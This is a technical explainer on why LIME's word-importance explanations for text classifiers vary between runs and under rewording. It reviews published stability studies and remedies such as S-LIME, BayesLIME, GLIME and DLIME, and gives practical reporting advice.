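Suppose we replace "soup" with "broth" in the review "The waiter was rude and the soup was cold". One classifier gives each word a fixed score, adds the scores and converts the total into a probability that the review is negative. "Rude" scores 2.0, "cold" 1.5, "soup" 0.4, and all other words, including "broth", zero.

A second classifier has learned to treat cold soup as a complaint, but the word "broth" was rare in its training data. It adds 2.5 for "cold" if the text contains "soup" and 1.0 if it doesn't. "Rude" again adds 2.0, and the other words add nothing.

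| Classifier | Text | Score lost by deleting "rude" | Score lost by deleting "cold" | Probability of "negative" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds fixed scores | soup | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.98 |
| | broth | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.97 |
| Links "cold" to "soup" | soup | 2.0 | 2.5 | 0.99 |
| | broth | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.95 |

If LIME reverses the order of "rude" and "cold" for the first classifier, it has made a mistake. For every sample that keeps "rude" and drops "cold", an equally likely sample does the opposite, and LIME weights both samples equally. The classifier always gives the one with "rude" the higher probability, so with enough samples "rude" gets the higher weight in both texts.

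For the second classifier, the same reversal is correct because deleting "cold" matters more than deleting "rude" in the original text but less after the rewording. A stability test would still count the reversal against LIME.

LIME's explanation could also stay the same when it should change. A surrogate fitted to the second classifier's score, with equal weight on every version of the text, averages the effect of "cold" over versions with and without "soup", which gives "cold" a weight of 1.75, below the 2.0 for "rude". LIME would rank "rude" first in both texts and pass the test, but it would miss the rewording's effect on the classifier.

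### The same text and two trained networks

In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) found that real networks can reach the same label in different ways. They trained pairs of classifiers on the same data with the same settings. The classifiers in each pair started from the same pretrained network, such as BERT or RoBERTa, and differed only in the random starting values of the layers added on top. Across four datasets and four networks, the two classifiers agreed on 88% to 98% of their predictions.

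Zafar and colleagues then explained texts on which both classifiers agreed, and compared the top quarter of the words in each explanation. They also compared a trained classifier with one whose added layers still held random values. The table gives the average Jaccard similarity, in percent:

| Explanation method | Two trained classifiers | Trained and untrained |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 65 | 29 |
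| Integrated gradients | 56 | 50 |
| SmoothGrad | 67 | 64 |
| Vanilla saliency | 68 | 69 |

A Jaccard similarity of 65% means the two explanations share about 79% of their top words. With integrated gradients, they share about 72%. Neither that method nor vanilla saliency (the plain slope of the network's output) draws random samples, and the texts are identical, so the differences must come from the classifiers. In one example, both classifiers called a review sentence about "a deftly wrought suspense yarn" positive. Vanilla saliency ranked "substance", "coloring" and "movie" among the top words for one classifier, and "heart", "suspense" and pieces of "deftly" for the other.

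Zafar and colleagues present this as a failure of the explanation methods, arguing that functionally equivalent classifiers should get the same explanation. But two classifiers are equivalent only if they give the same output for every possible input. Classifiers that agree on most labels can still give different probabilities, and their predictions can differ on texts with words missing. Their explanations may therefore differ because the classifiers base their predictions on different features.

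Zafar and colleagues suggest redundancy as one cause. If a review praises a film in five different words, a model from one training run may rely on "superb" and a model from another on "moving". A single classifier might also shift from one word to the other when someone rewords the sentence. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes the model itself as one sample from a learning process and concludes that an explanation should plausibly reflect some of the uncertainty from training, though nobody has settled on a principled way to do this.

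Zafar and colleagues did not test LIME. KernelSHAP is the closest method to LIME in their table, since both remove random sets of words and fit a weighted linear model. The 65% figure for KernelSHAP includes sampling noise, and they don't report how well two KernelSHAP runs on the same classifier agree.

Vanilla saliency picked out much the same words whether or not the classifier's added layers had been trained. This is a reason for caution about the gradient methods, because a method that responds so little to the classifier's final layers could easily look stable under rewording too.

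### Holding the probability nearly constant

Yin, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Sensitivity and Stability of Model Interpretations in NLP*, used a stricter rewording test than one that checks only the label. They replaced at most four words with synonyms and let the probability of the predicted category change by no more than 0.1 for BERT. Their search started with the words that the explanation ranked highest and chose the replacements that changed the ranking most. They tested 200 texts from each of three datasets and averaged the results over three training runs. These are the rank correlations between the old and new explanations of BERT:

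| Texts | Average length in words | LIME | Occlusion | Vanilla gradient | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 19 | 0.458 | 0.604 | 0.850 | −0.343 |
| News | 36 | 0.115 | 0.609 | 0.843 | −0.392 |
| Yelp reviews | 120 | 0.002 | 0.662 | 0.798 | −0.254 |

Vanilla gradient is the same method as vanilla saliency, so its high scores may partly reflect how weakly it responds to the classifier. Occlusion is a fairer comparison for LIME because, like LIME, it needs only the classifier's outputs, but it involves no random sampling. It blanks out one word at a time and records the drop in the output.

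Occlusion's score stays at 0.60 or above at every length, while LIME's falls almost to zero as the texts get longer. If the basis for BERT's predictions had changed completely, occlusion's score should have fallen too. Sampling noise more likely explains most of the gap, because Yin and colleagues used between 100 and 800 samples per LIME explanation, which is very few for a text of 120 words.

The column of random scores also directly measures a bias in searches like XAIFooler's. Two random rankings have an average correlation of zero, but a search that keeps the worst of many will find negative correlations. For a text of 120 words, the lowest correlation to expect among 200 random rankings is roughly −0.254. LIME's 0.002 on Yelp reviews is therefore better than pure noise, though not by much.

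Rank correlation also makes LIME look worse than a user would find it, because it counts every word, and most words in a long review have weights near zero, so their order means little. When Yin and colleagues removed the words that each method ranked highest, BERT's confidence fell most with LIME's choices, by an average of 0.46 to 0.56 depending on the dataset. LIME seems to have found important words despite its unstable ranking.

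That result also needs some caution. Ju and colleagues showed that removal tests favour methods that alter texts in the same way as the test does. They could make any of three methods come out best by choosing whether the test deleted, replaced or padded words. LIME works by removing words, so a removal test suits it.

LIME's correlations for a BiLSTM, an older and simpler type of network, were 0.563, 0.292 and 0.137. These were higher than for BERT on all three datasets, even though Yin and colleagues let the BiLSTM's probability change by up to 0.2. The classifier therefore seems to affect LIME's stability, although Yin and colleagues may also have used different numbers of samples for the two networks.

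A tight limit on how much the probability can change doesn't guarantee that the classifier's reasons stay the same. In the soup example, the second classifier's probability changed by only 0.04. In one of Yin and colleagues' rewordings, "general motors" became "comprehensive motors" and "billion" became "trillion", and BERT's output changed by 0.00. They acknowledge that further analysis would be needed to tell whether the model or the explanation method causes a low score.

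### Dividing by the change inside the classifier

Another approach is to measure how much the rewording changed the classifier's internal representation of the text. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, argue that an explanation should vary when the model's behaviour does. They give the example of a small network that sorts points into two classes. Points that were moved slightly kept their class, but the network's internal representation of some of them looked more like the other class.

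They propose a measure called relative representation stability. Write x for the input, x′ for a nearby input with the same predicted category, e for the explanation and ℒ for the numbers in one of the network's internal layers. The measure is

RRS = max over x′ of ‖(eₓ − eₓ′) / eₓ‖ / max( ‖(ℒₓ − ℒₓ′) / ℒₓ‖, ε )

The divisions inside the double bars apply to each number separately, so both parts measure proportional change. The small constant ε prevents division by zero. Despite the name, a high value means an unstable explanation.

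If an explanation changes by 50% while the classifier's internal layer changes by 5%, the ratio is 10, which suggests that the instability comes from the explainer. If both change by 50%, the ratio is 1, and the explanation has changed only in proportion to the classifier.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's continuity test divides by the change in the input instead, so its score combines how much the classifier's internal state changes with the input and how much the explanation changes with that state. Agarwal and colleagues proved that their input-based measure can't exceed RRS times a factor that depends on how steeply the internal layer responds to the input. An explanation can therefore score badly on the input-based measure because the classifier responds steeply to its input.

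For users who can't see inside a classifier, Agarwal and colleagues offer relative output stability, which divides the change in the explanation by the change in the raw scores that the network converts into probabilities. LIME's users could calculate this, but it would lead them to blame LIME whenever a classifier reached the same score for a different reason, as the spam filter did when "bill" replaced "invoice".

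Agarwal and colleagues tested seven methods, including LIME with 1,000 samples, on three tabular datasets on credit, bail and income. No method was completely stable, and SmoothGrad did best on the measures that use the classifier's behaviour. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) describes later work in which SHAP's stability varied between datasets, so stability doesn't depend on the method alone.

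RRS would need changes before it could work for LIME on text. Like the continuity test, it requires both explanations to have the same features. It also divides each change in a word's weight by the original weight, so a move from 0.001 to 0.011 counts as a change of 1,000%, and a typical text has many words with weights that small. RRS then divides the result by the change in an internal layer, which can change in ways that the rest of the network ignores. A large change of that kind would lower the score and make an unstable explanation look stable.

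### When the classifier is a language model

Zhang and colleagues ran LIME only on BERT. A search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that measures LIME's stability when the classifier is a large language model. *LIME-LLM* (2026) uses a language model to fill the gaps in LIME's samples, not as the classifier.

Language models would add another source of variation. BERT gives the same fragment the same probability each time, apart from tiny numerical differences. A language model usually picks its words at random from a probability distribution, so it may call a fragment positive once and negative the next time. *LAMP* (2025) cites evidence that the outputs can vary considerably even with identical inputs and settings. Fixing LIME's random seed would therefore not guarantee the same explanation.

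The simplified case from earlier gives an idea of the size. With 5,000 samples and residuals of 0.2, the standard error of a word's weight was 0.0057. Suppose that LIME records one randomly chosen label per fragment, as 1 or 0, instead of a probability:

| Chance that the model calls a fragment positive | Standard error of a weight | Samples needed to bring it back to 0.0057 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability read directly | 0.0057 | 5,000 |
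| 90% | 0.010 | about 16,000 |
| 50% | 0.015 | about 36,000 |

If the model's provider reveals the probability of each label, LIME can use those probabilities and avoid most of the extra noise. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists several quantities that someone might explain for a language model, including the score of a single token, the probability of a whole answer and whether the answer is correct. The features could be words, sentences or the instructions in the prompt. Two explanations can therefore differ because their users asked about different quantities or features.

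In *llmSHAP*, Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) studied how the same randomness affects Shapley values, on which SHAP is based. These values normally add up to the difference between the model's output for the full text and its output for an empty one, because the calculation uses the output for each partial text more than once and the repeated terms cancel. If the model gives different answers for the same partial text, the terms don't cancel and the sum is no longer guaranteed. Naudot and colleagues restore the guarantee by storing the first answer for each partial text and reusing it.

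Storing the classifier's outputs would help LIME less. In a text of 30 distinct words, most of the 5,000 fragments occur only once, so LIME would rarely reuse an output within a run. Keeping the outputs for later runs would make the runs agree more often, but it would also preserve any outputs that were unrepresentative by chance, just as a fixed seed preserves an unrepresentative sample.

### An experiment that would separate the sources

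If a classifier's outputs are repeatable, an experimenter could separate LIME's share of the instability from the classifier's by making the same deletions in the original text and the copy with a replaced word. For example, if LIME deletes "the" and "was" from "The film was good", it would also delete them from "The movie was good", leaving "film good" and "movie good". "Movie" would count as the same feature as "film".

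Write y for the list of outputs on the fragments of the original text, and y′ for the outputs on the matched fragments of the reworded one. Before LIME cuts its list to ten words, the change in the word weights is

E(d′) − E(d) = A (y′ − y)

where A is a table of numbers that depends only on the deletions and LIME's settings. If the classifier gives every matched pair the same output, y′ − y is zero and the explanation can't change. Any change that remains with unlimited samples must therefore start with the classifier.

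Not every such change is a good one, though, because many of the fragments are far from the original text. Since the formula is a sum over fragments, the experimenter could split the change in the weight of "joint" into a part from fragments missing at most a tenth of the words and a part from all the others. If most of the change came from the nearly complete fragments, the classifier would be treating the reworded text differently, and the change in LIME's explanation would be correct. If most came from fragments missing at least half the words, the explanation would have changed because of artificial texts, and the classifier might be treating the two full texts alike.

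Repeating this with 20 sets of deletions would show how much sampling noise remains. Running it on a classifier that adds fixed word scores would provide a check, because LIME should still rank the other words in the same order. Each set needs no more queries than the two explanations in an ordinary rewording test. A search found no study that has made this comparison for LIME on text.

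## Can LIME be made more stable on text?

The best-known remedies aim at variation between repeat runs, and their developers tested nearly all of them on tables or images.

### Deciding how many samples are enough

Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, use a statistical test to decide when LIME has enough samples. (Gaudel and colleagues' s-LIME is a different method with nearly the same name.) S-LIME builds the explanation one feature at a time. At each step it picks the feature that correlates most strongly with whatever the surrogate has not yet captured, then tests whether that feature would probably beat the runner-up again with fresh samples. If the lead is too small, it calculates a larger number of samples and starts again:

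n′ = n × (z required / z observed)²

Here z is the size of the lead divided by its sampling error. Suppose z is 1 with 1,000 samples, and the test requires 1.645, the usual value for 95% confidence. S-LIME takes about 2,700 samples. If z is only 0.1, the number rises to about 270,000. The user can set a maximum number of samples to keep such cases from running too long. When S-LIME reaches it, it stops testing and accepts whichever feature is ahead, so near-ties stay unresolved and the list doesn't mark them.

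Zhou and colleagues tested S-LIME on tabular and medical data, but not on text. For one patient in a breast cancer dataset, two runs of LIME had the same top feature 61% of the time, while S-LIME's top four features never changed. For two patients in a sepsis dataset with 600 features, LIME's average Jaccard similarity was between 0.17 and 0.37, depending on how many top features were compared, and S-LIME's was between 0.78 and 1. But LIME used 1,000 samples in these comparisons, while S-LIME could use up to 10,000 for the cancer data and 100,000 for sepsis. The results show that extra samples help, but not that S-LIME's test is better than using a large fixed number of samples. The main experiments measured stability, not fidelity.

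S-LIME should work on text because it needs only the samples and outputs that LIME already has. When a user asks for six words or fewer, the lime package selects them one at a time, and Zhou and colleagues say S-LIME's test suits that kind of selection. But they compared only the top two candidates at each step, and in a long review many words may score almost as well as the top one.

BayesLIME, which Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, reports an interval around each weight, such as 0.10 ± 0.01. For the same samples, its central estimates are identical to LIME's, so the intervals reveal instability without reducing it. They also help a user choose n. After a small first batch, the total number of samples needed for a 95% interval of ±W is

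n = 4s² / (π̄ × (W/1.96)²)

where s² is the surrogate's average weighted squared error and π̄ is the average weight of a sample. (The paper calls W the width of the interval, but the formula makes it half the width.) With the residual spread of 0.2 from the earlier calculation and equal weights, s² is 0.04, and an interval of ±0.01 takes about 6,100 samples. The formula assumes that each word has an even chance of deletion. With the lime package's own sampling rule and default kernel, a long text needs about 12,600 samples for ±0.01.

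Slack and colleagues' tests included two tabular and two image datasets, and they report that their explanations were on average 53% more stable than LIME's and SHAP's. BayesLIME's estimates match LIME's when both use the same samples, so the gain presumably comes from better samples. BayesLIME can concentrate its queries on samples where the surrogate's prediction is least certain, which made it up to twice as fast.

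The interval reflects only sampling error, so even a narrow one can contain a misleading weight, such as the weight of "prize" in the spam-filter example.

### Changing where the samples fall

A wider kernel makes LIME's explanations more stable but less local. OptiLIME, which Visani, Bagli and Chesani proposed in 2020 for diagnostic algorithms, not text, chooses a kernel width that balances stability against fidelity. Zhou and colleagues point out that choosing a width doesn't improve stability at any given width.

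Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, try to avoid the trade-off by drawing samples close to the original in the first place. LIME draws many distant samples and then gives them little weight, which wastes queries. The number of equally weighted samples that a weighted set is worth is roughly

(Σπ)² / Σπ²

If one sample has a weight of 1 and nine have a weight of 0.01, the ten together carry about as much information as 1.2 equally weighted samples. The result depends almost entirely on which close text was drawn, so it changes from run to run. GLIME builds the weights into the sampling rule, drawing close samples often and distant ones rarely, and then counts them all equally. This version, called GLIME-Binomial, gives the same explanation as LIME with unlimited samples, but its estimates vary less when the number of samples is limited.

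How much this helps depends on the kernel width. The next table applies the earlier calculation to a text with many distinct words, with 5,000 samples and a residual spread of 0.2:

| Kernel width (ν) | Standard error with LIME's weighting | Standard error with samples drawn locally | Samples LIME needs to match it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.023 | 0.011 | 22,000 |
| 0.10 | 0.013 | 0.0085 | 12,000 |
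| 0.25 (default) | 0.0081 | 0.0069 | 6,800 |
| Unlimited | 0.0069 | 0.0069 | 5,000 |

At the default width for text, drawing samples locally would reduce the standard error by only about 14%. It would help more at narrow widths, which otherwise need far more samples. (The table holds the residual spread constant, although a linear surrogate usually fits close samples better, so it probably exaggerates the errors at narrow widths.)

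Tan and colleagues found a much bigger difference on images because they measured distance differently. With their width of 0.25 and 20 superpixels, an image missing half its superpixels has a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰. The penalty on large coefficients then overwhelms the data and shrinks all the coefficients towards zero. The lime package gives a text missing half its words a weight of 0.50, so this diagnosis doesn't apply to its default settings for text.

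They ran each method with ten random seeds on 100 photographs and compared the top 20 superpixels. At a width of 0.25, LIME's Jaccard similarity was still about 0.4 with more than 2,000 samples, while GLIME-Binomial reached 0.95 with 128. That looks like an overwhelming win, but the published sampling formula suggests a less flattering explanation:

| Width (σ) | Chance that a sample omits a given superpixel | GLIME-Binomial's Jaccard similarity with 1,024 samples |
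|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.00001% | 0.998 |
| 0.5 | 1.8% | 0.772 |
| 1 | 27% | 0.725 |
| 5 | 49% | 0.661 |

If an image has 50 superpixels and the program follows the formula, more than 99% of runs at the narrowest width would consist of 1,024 copies of the intact image. These copies would all give the same output, so the surrogate would have no variation to fit and could rank the superpixels in the same arbitrary order every time. GLIME also had a higher R², but that doesn't rule out this problem, because R² can't measure fit when the outputs don't vary. The results at wider settings are more believable, and GLIME's advantage over LIME was smaller there.

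Tan and colleagues also tested GLIME-Binomial on text, using DistilBERT and 100 film reviews. It was more stable than LIME at every width and number of samples they tried, and the gain was largest at narrow widths. But for a review with 140 distinct words, the sampling formula at a width of 0.25 would remove no words from any of the 2,048 samples in about 97% of runs, and those runs would all give the same explanation. The gains at wider settings are therefore better evidence that local sampling helps on text.

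Another version, GLIME-Gauss, adds small random numbers to the input. This suits pixels, but a word can't be changed by a small amount. *ABLE*, a method for tabular data by Khadka, Lei and colleagues (2025), has the same limitation. It adds noise to a case, finds pairs of points just on either side of the boundary where the prediction changes, and fits the surrogate to those pairs. Across 18 combinations of dataset and neural network, it had the highest fidelity in 16 and ranked best for stability in 12. A version for text would need word replacements that barely change the prediction, so it would have the same problems as TextFooler's synonyms.

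### Adding information from outside the samples

BayLIME combines LIME's estimate with a value that the user supplies in advance, called a prior. For a single feature, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *BayLIME*, show that the result is a weighted average:

weight = (λ × prior + m × LIME's estimate) / (λ + m)

Here the prior counts as λ samples, and the new samples count as m after weighting. Suppose the prior for "boring" is 0.10 and λ equals m. If two runs of LIME give 0.02 and 0.06, BayLIME gives 0.06 and 0.08. The gap between runs has halved, but if the true weight is 0.04, both answers are now too high. According to the BayLIME paper, a bad prior could make explanations "consistently and robustly bad".

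Zhao and colleagues tested BayLIME on house prices, breast cancer data and images, but not on text. Without an informative prior, it was no more consistent than LIME. With an informative prior, consistency sometimes fell and then rose again as they added samples. With very few samples, the explanation was mostly the prior, which never changes, so consistency can be highest when the explanation contains the least information about the classifier.

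The BayLIME paper does measure fidelity on images. In one test, it explained networks sabotaged to misread traffic signs whenever a small trigger pattern appears, so the correct explanation was known. BayLIME's overlap with the trigger was 0.406 for one network and 0.637 for another, compared with 0.385 and 0.599 for LIME. The prior came from a program that detects such triggers, and few people explaining a film review will have a prior as good. They could use a word's average weight in other reviews, but that would pull "good" towards a positive weight even after "not".

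DLIME, by Zafar and Khan (2019), removes the randomness altogether. It groups the classifier's training data into clusters, finds the cluster nearest to the case being explained, and fits the surrogate to the real cases in it. Raza, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ITL-LIME*, extend this idea to small datasets by borrowing similar cases from a larger one. They compared their method with DLIME and other variants on medical and student data, all of it tabular. The next table shows the results for a neural network that predicts diabetes, averaged over 40 patients:

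| Method | Jaccard similarity of the top 3 features over 5 runs | Fidelity (AUC) | Sensitivity to input noise (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.79 | 0.809 | 1.06 |
| S-LIME | 0.97 | 0.859 | 0.86 |
| BayLIME | 1.00 | 0.806 | 0.91 |
| DLIME | 1.00 | 0.864 | 0.92 |
| ITL-LIME | 1.00 | 0.904 | 0.79 |

AUC measures how well the surrogate's scores separate the cases that the network assigns to different classes. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. BayLIME scored 1.00 for stability but had slightly lower fidelity than LIME. S-LIME was less stable than BayLIME, but its surrogate matched the network more closely.

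DLIME scores 1.00 because it draws no random samples, so a second run repeats the same calculation. The same is true of ITL-LIME unless someone retrains the program that weights its neighbours. Any method that always gives the same output would score 1.00, even one that just listed the words alphabetically. The last column is more informative for these methods. It shows that DLIME was more sensitive to small input changes than S-LIME, despite its perfect score on unchanged inputs.

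### Real neighbours for a sentence

DLIME works on a table of patients because every patient has an age and a blood pressure, but reviews don't share features in this way. If a word appears in 1% of reviews, about two of 200 neighbouring reviews will contain it, and those two will differ from the others in dozens of other words. The surrogate can't separate the effects of these words on the classifier's output.

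A version for text would need a measure of distance between whole texts, such as one based on a sentence encoder, and would inherit that encoder's weaknesses. It would also need features that many texts share, such as a complaint about the plot in a review. The user would learn which complaints affect the classifier's prediction, but not which words triggered them. The user would also need access to a large collection of similar texts.

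Even then, stability under rewording could be deceptive. If "The film was good" and "The movie was good" fell into the same cluster, DLIME would build both explanations from the same neighbours, so they would probably agree even if the classifier treated "film" and "movie" differently.

### Phrases, filled gaps and generated texts

Using phrases or sentences as features is a more promising way to reduce variation between repeat runs, because LIME then has fewer weights to estimate. If each sentence can be kept or removed, a 12-sentence review has only 2¹² = 4,096 versions, fewer than the 5,000 samples LIME uses by default. A program could run the classifier on all of them, and repeat runs would then be identical because there would be no sampling error. Treating "not good" as one feature would also avoid dividing its effect between two words.

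The closest recent evidence comes from images of documents. Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, compared ordinary superpixels with regions that follow the layout of a page. The insertion score in their results measures how quickly a network's confidence returns when the highest-ranked regions are restored first to a blank page:

| Regions | Rank correlation between runs | Fidelity (R²) | Insertion score (higher is better) |
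|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift superpixels (LIME's default) | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| SLIC superpixels | 0.79 | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| Blocks of text | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.59 |

Explanations became less stable as the page was divided more finely. But the most stable choice, a coarse grid that ignored the text, wasn't the most accurate. Dividing the page into blocks of text also revealed a fault in the network, which relied on identification codes printed on the documents. The code was the most important block in 15 of 60 documents, but with SLIC it was among the top five regions in only 5 of those 15. For text, this suggests splitting at natural boundaries instead of every ten words. Large features still have a drawback, because a sentence with a high weight might contain both an insult and the name of a religious group, and a moderator needs to know which one the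 classifier used.

Another idea is to have a language model fill the gaps in LIME's samples, as *LIME-LLM* does, so that the classifier receives complete sentences. This could make repeat runs less stable. That happened when Lindl and colleagues filled gaps in images, even though their samples were much more realistic than LIME's, scoring 6.7 against 30.5 on a measure of distance from real photographs.

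Lindl and colleagues also found that the image generator could undo the deletion. When it filled a gap that had contained three rose hips, it used traces left at the edges to redraw them. A language model could easily do the same. If LIME deletes "awful" from "The film was awful and I walked out", the model may well supply "terrible". The classifier's output would then hardly change, and "awful" would get a weight near zero. Lindl and colleagues enlarged the gaps to hide the traces, but in a text the whole rest of the sentence may be the clue.

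A language model could also write complete neighbouring texts, but it would have to change words independently for LIME to separate their effects. If it usually replaces "slow" and "boring" together, so that their presence has a correlation of 0.9, the standard errors of their weights are about 2.3 times as large as with no correlation. Reusing the same generated texts would make every run agree, but only in the way a fixed random seed does.

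### Rewording needs a different remedy

Reducing sampling noise should make LIME's explanations somewhat more stable when a text is reworded. The diabetes results fit this, since S-LIME was less sensitive to input noise than LIME. But more samples can't remove the part of the change in an explanation that comes from the classifier.

A program could make the explanations more stable by explaining several paraphrases of a text and averaging the weights of matching words or sentences. The averages would show what matters across typical wordings, which is useful for studying the classifier in general. Averaging would be a poor choice for the patient with the winter rash, because the doctor needs to know that the importance of "joint" may depend on whether the patient wrote "gets" or "becomes". In such cases it's better to report the explanations separately.

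If the classifier causes the instability, retraining it on reworded texts may not be enough to fix it. In Sinha and colleagues' noisy results for film reviews, the retrained BERT mostly had less stable explanations than the other two classifiers.

### What to do now

Users can run LIME ten times with different seeds and average the weights. Ten runs of 5,000 samples take about as much computation as one run of 50,000 and give averages about as precise, and they also show how much each weight varies. It's best to ask for all the words in each run and shorten the list after averaging. Otherwise some words will appear in only a few of the ten lists, and the other weights will shift whenever the selection changes.

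The report should then give a range for each word. These invented results are for a negative review:

| Word | Average weight | Range over 10 runs | How often it beat the next word |
|---|---|---|---|
| dull | 0.21 | 0.19 to 0.23 | 6 of 10 runs |
| boring | 0.20 | 0.18 to 0.22 | 10 of 10 runs |
| ending | 0.09 | 0.07 to 0.11 | – |

"Dull" and "boring" should share first place, with "ending" third. A reasonable rule is to call two words tied unless one beats the other in at least nine of ten runs. If the words were equal, a result that lopsided would occur only about 2% of the time. Very small differences can pass this test when n is large, so users should also ignore gaps too small to affect their decision.

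Longer texts need more samples. In *What does LIME really see in images?*, Garreau and Mardaoui (2021) proved a guarantee for images in which the number of samples that is enough grows with the seventh power of the number of superpixels. As with the guarantee for text, this is far too pessimistic to use as a setting. As a simpler guide, doubling the number of words in the same range of weights halves the gaps between them, so separating them takes four times as many samples. Users who care only about the top few words can start with 5,000 samples and increase n until those words stop changing places or are clearly tied.

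It's also worth repeating the analysis at a second kernel width, such as 50 instead of the package's default of 25. If a word's weight changes sign, as it did for "good" in "not good", the report should note the change instead of giving a single number. It should also name the software and give n, the kernel width and R².

To check how rewording affects an explanation, a user can write a few paraphrases by hand, confirm that the classifier's probability barely changes, and run LIME ten times on each. If the ranges of weights for a word such as "joint" don't overlap between two versions, the user can delete the word from both full texts and compare the drops in probability. If the drops differ by about as much as the weights do, the classifier itself is responding to the wording.
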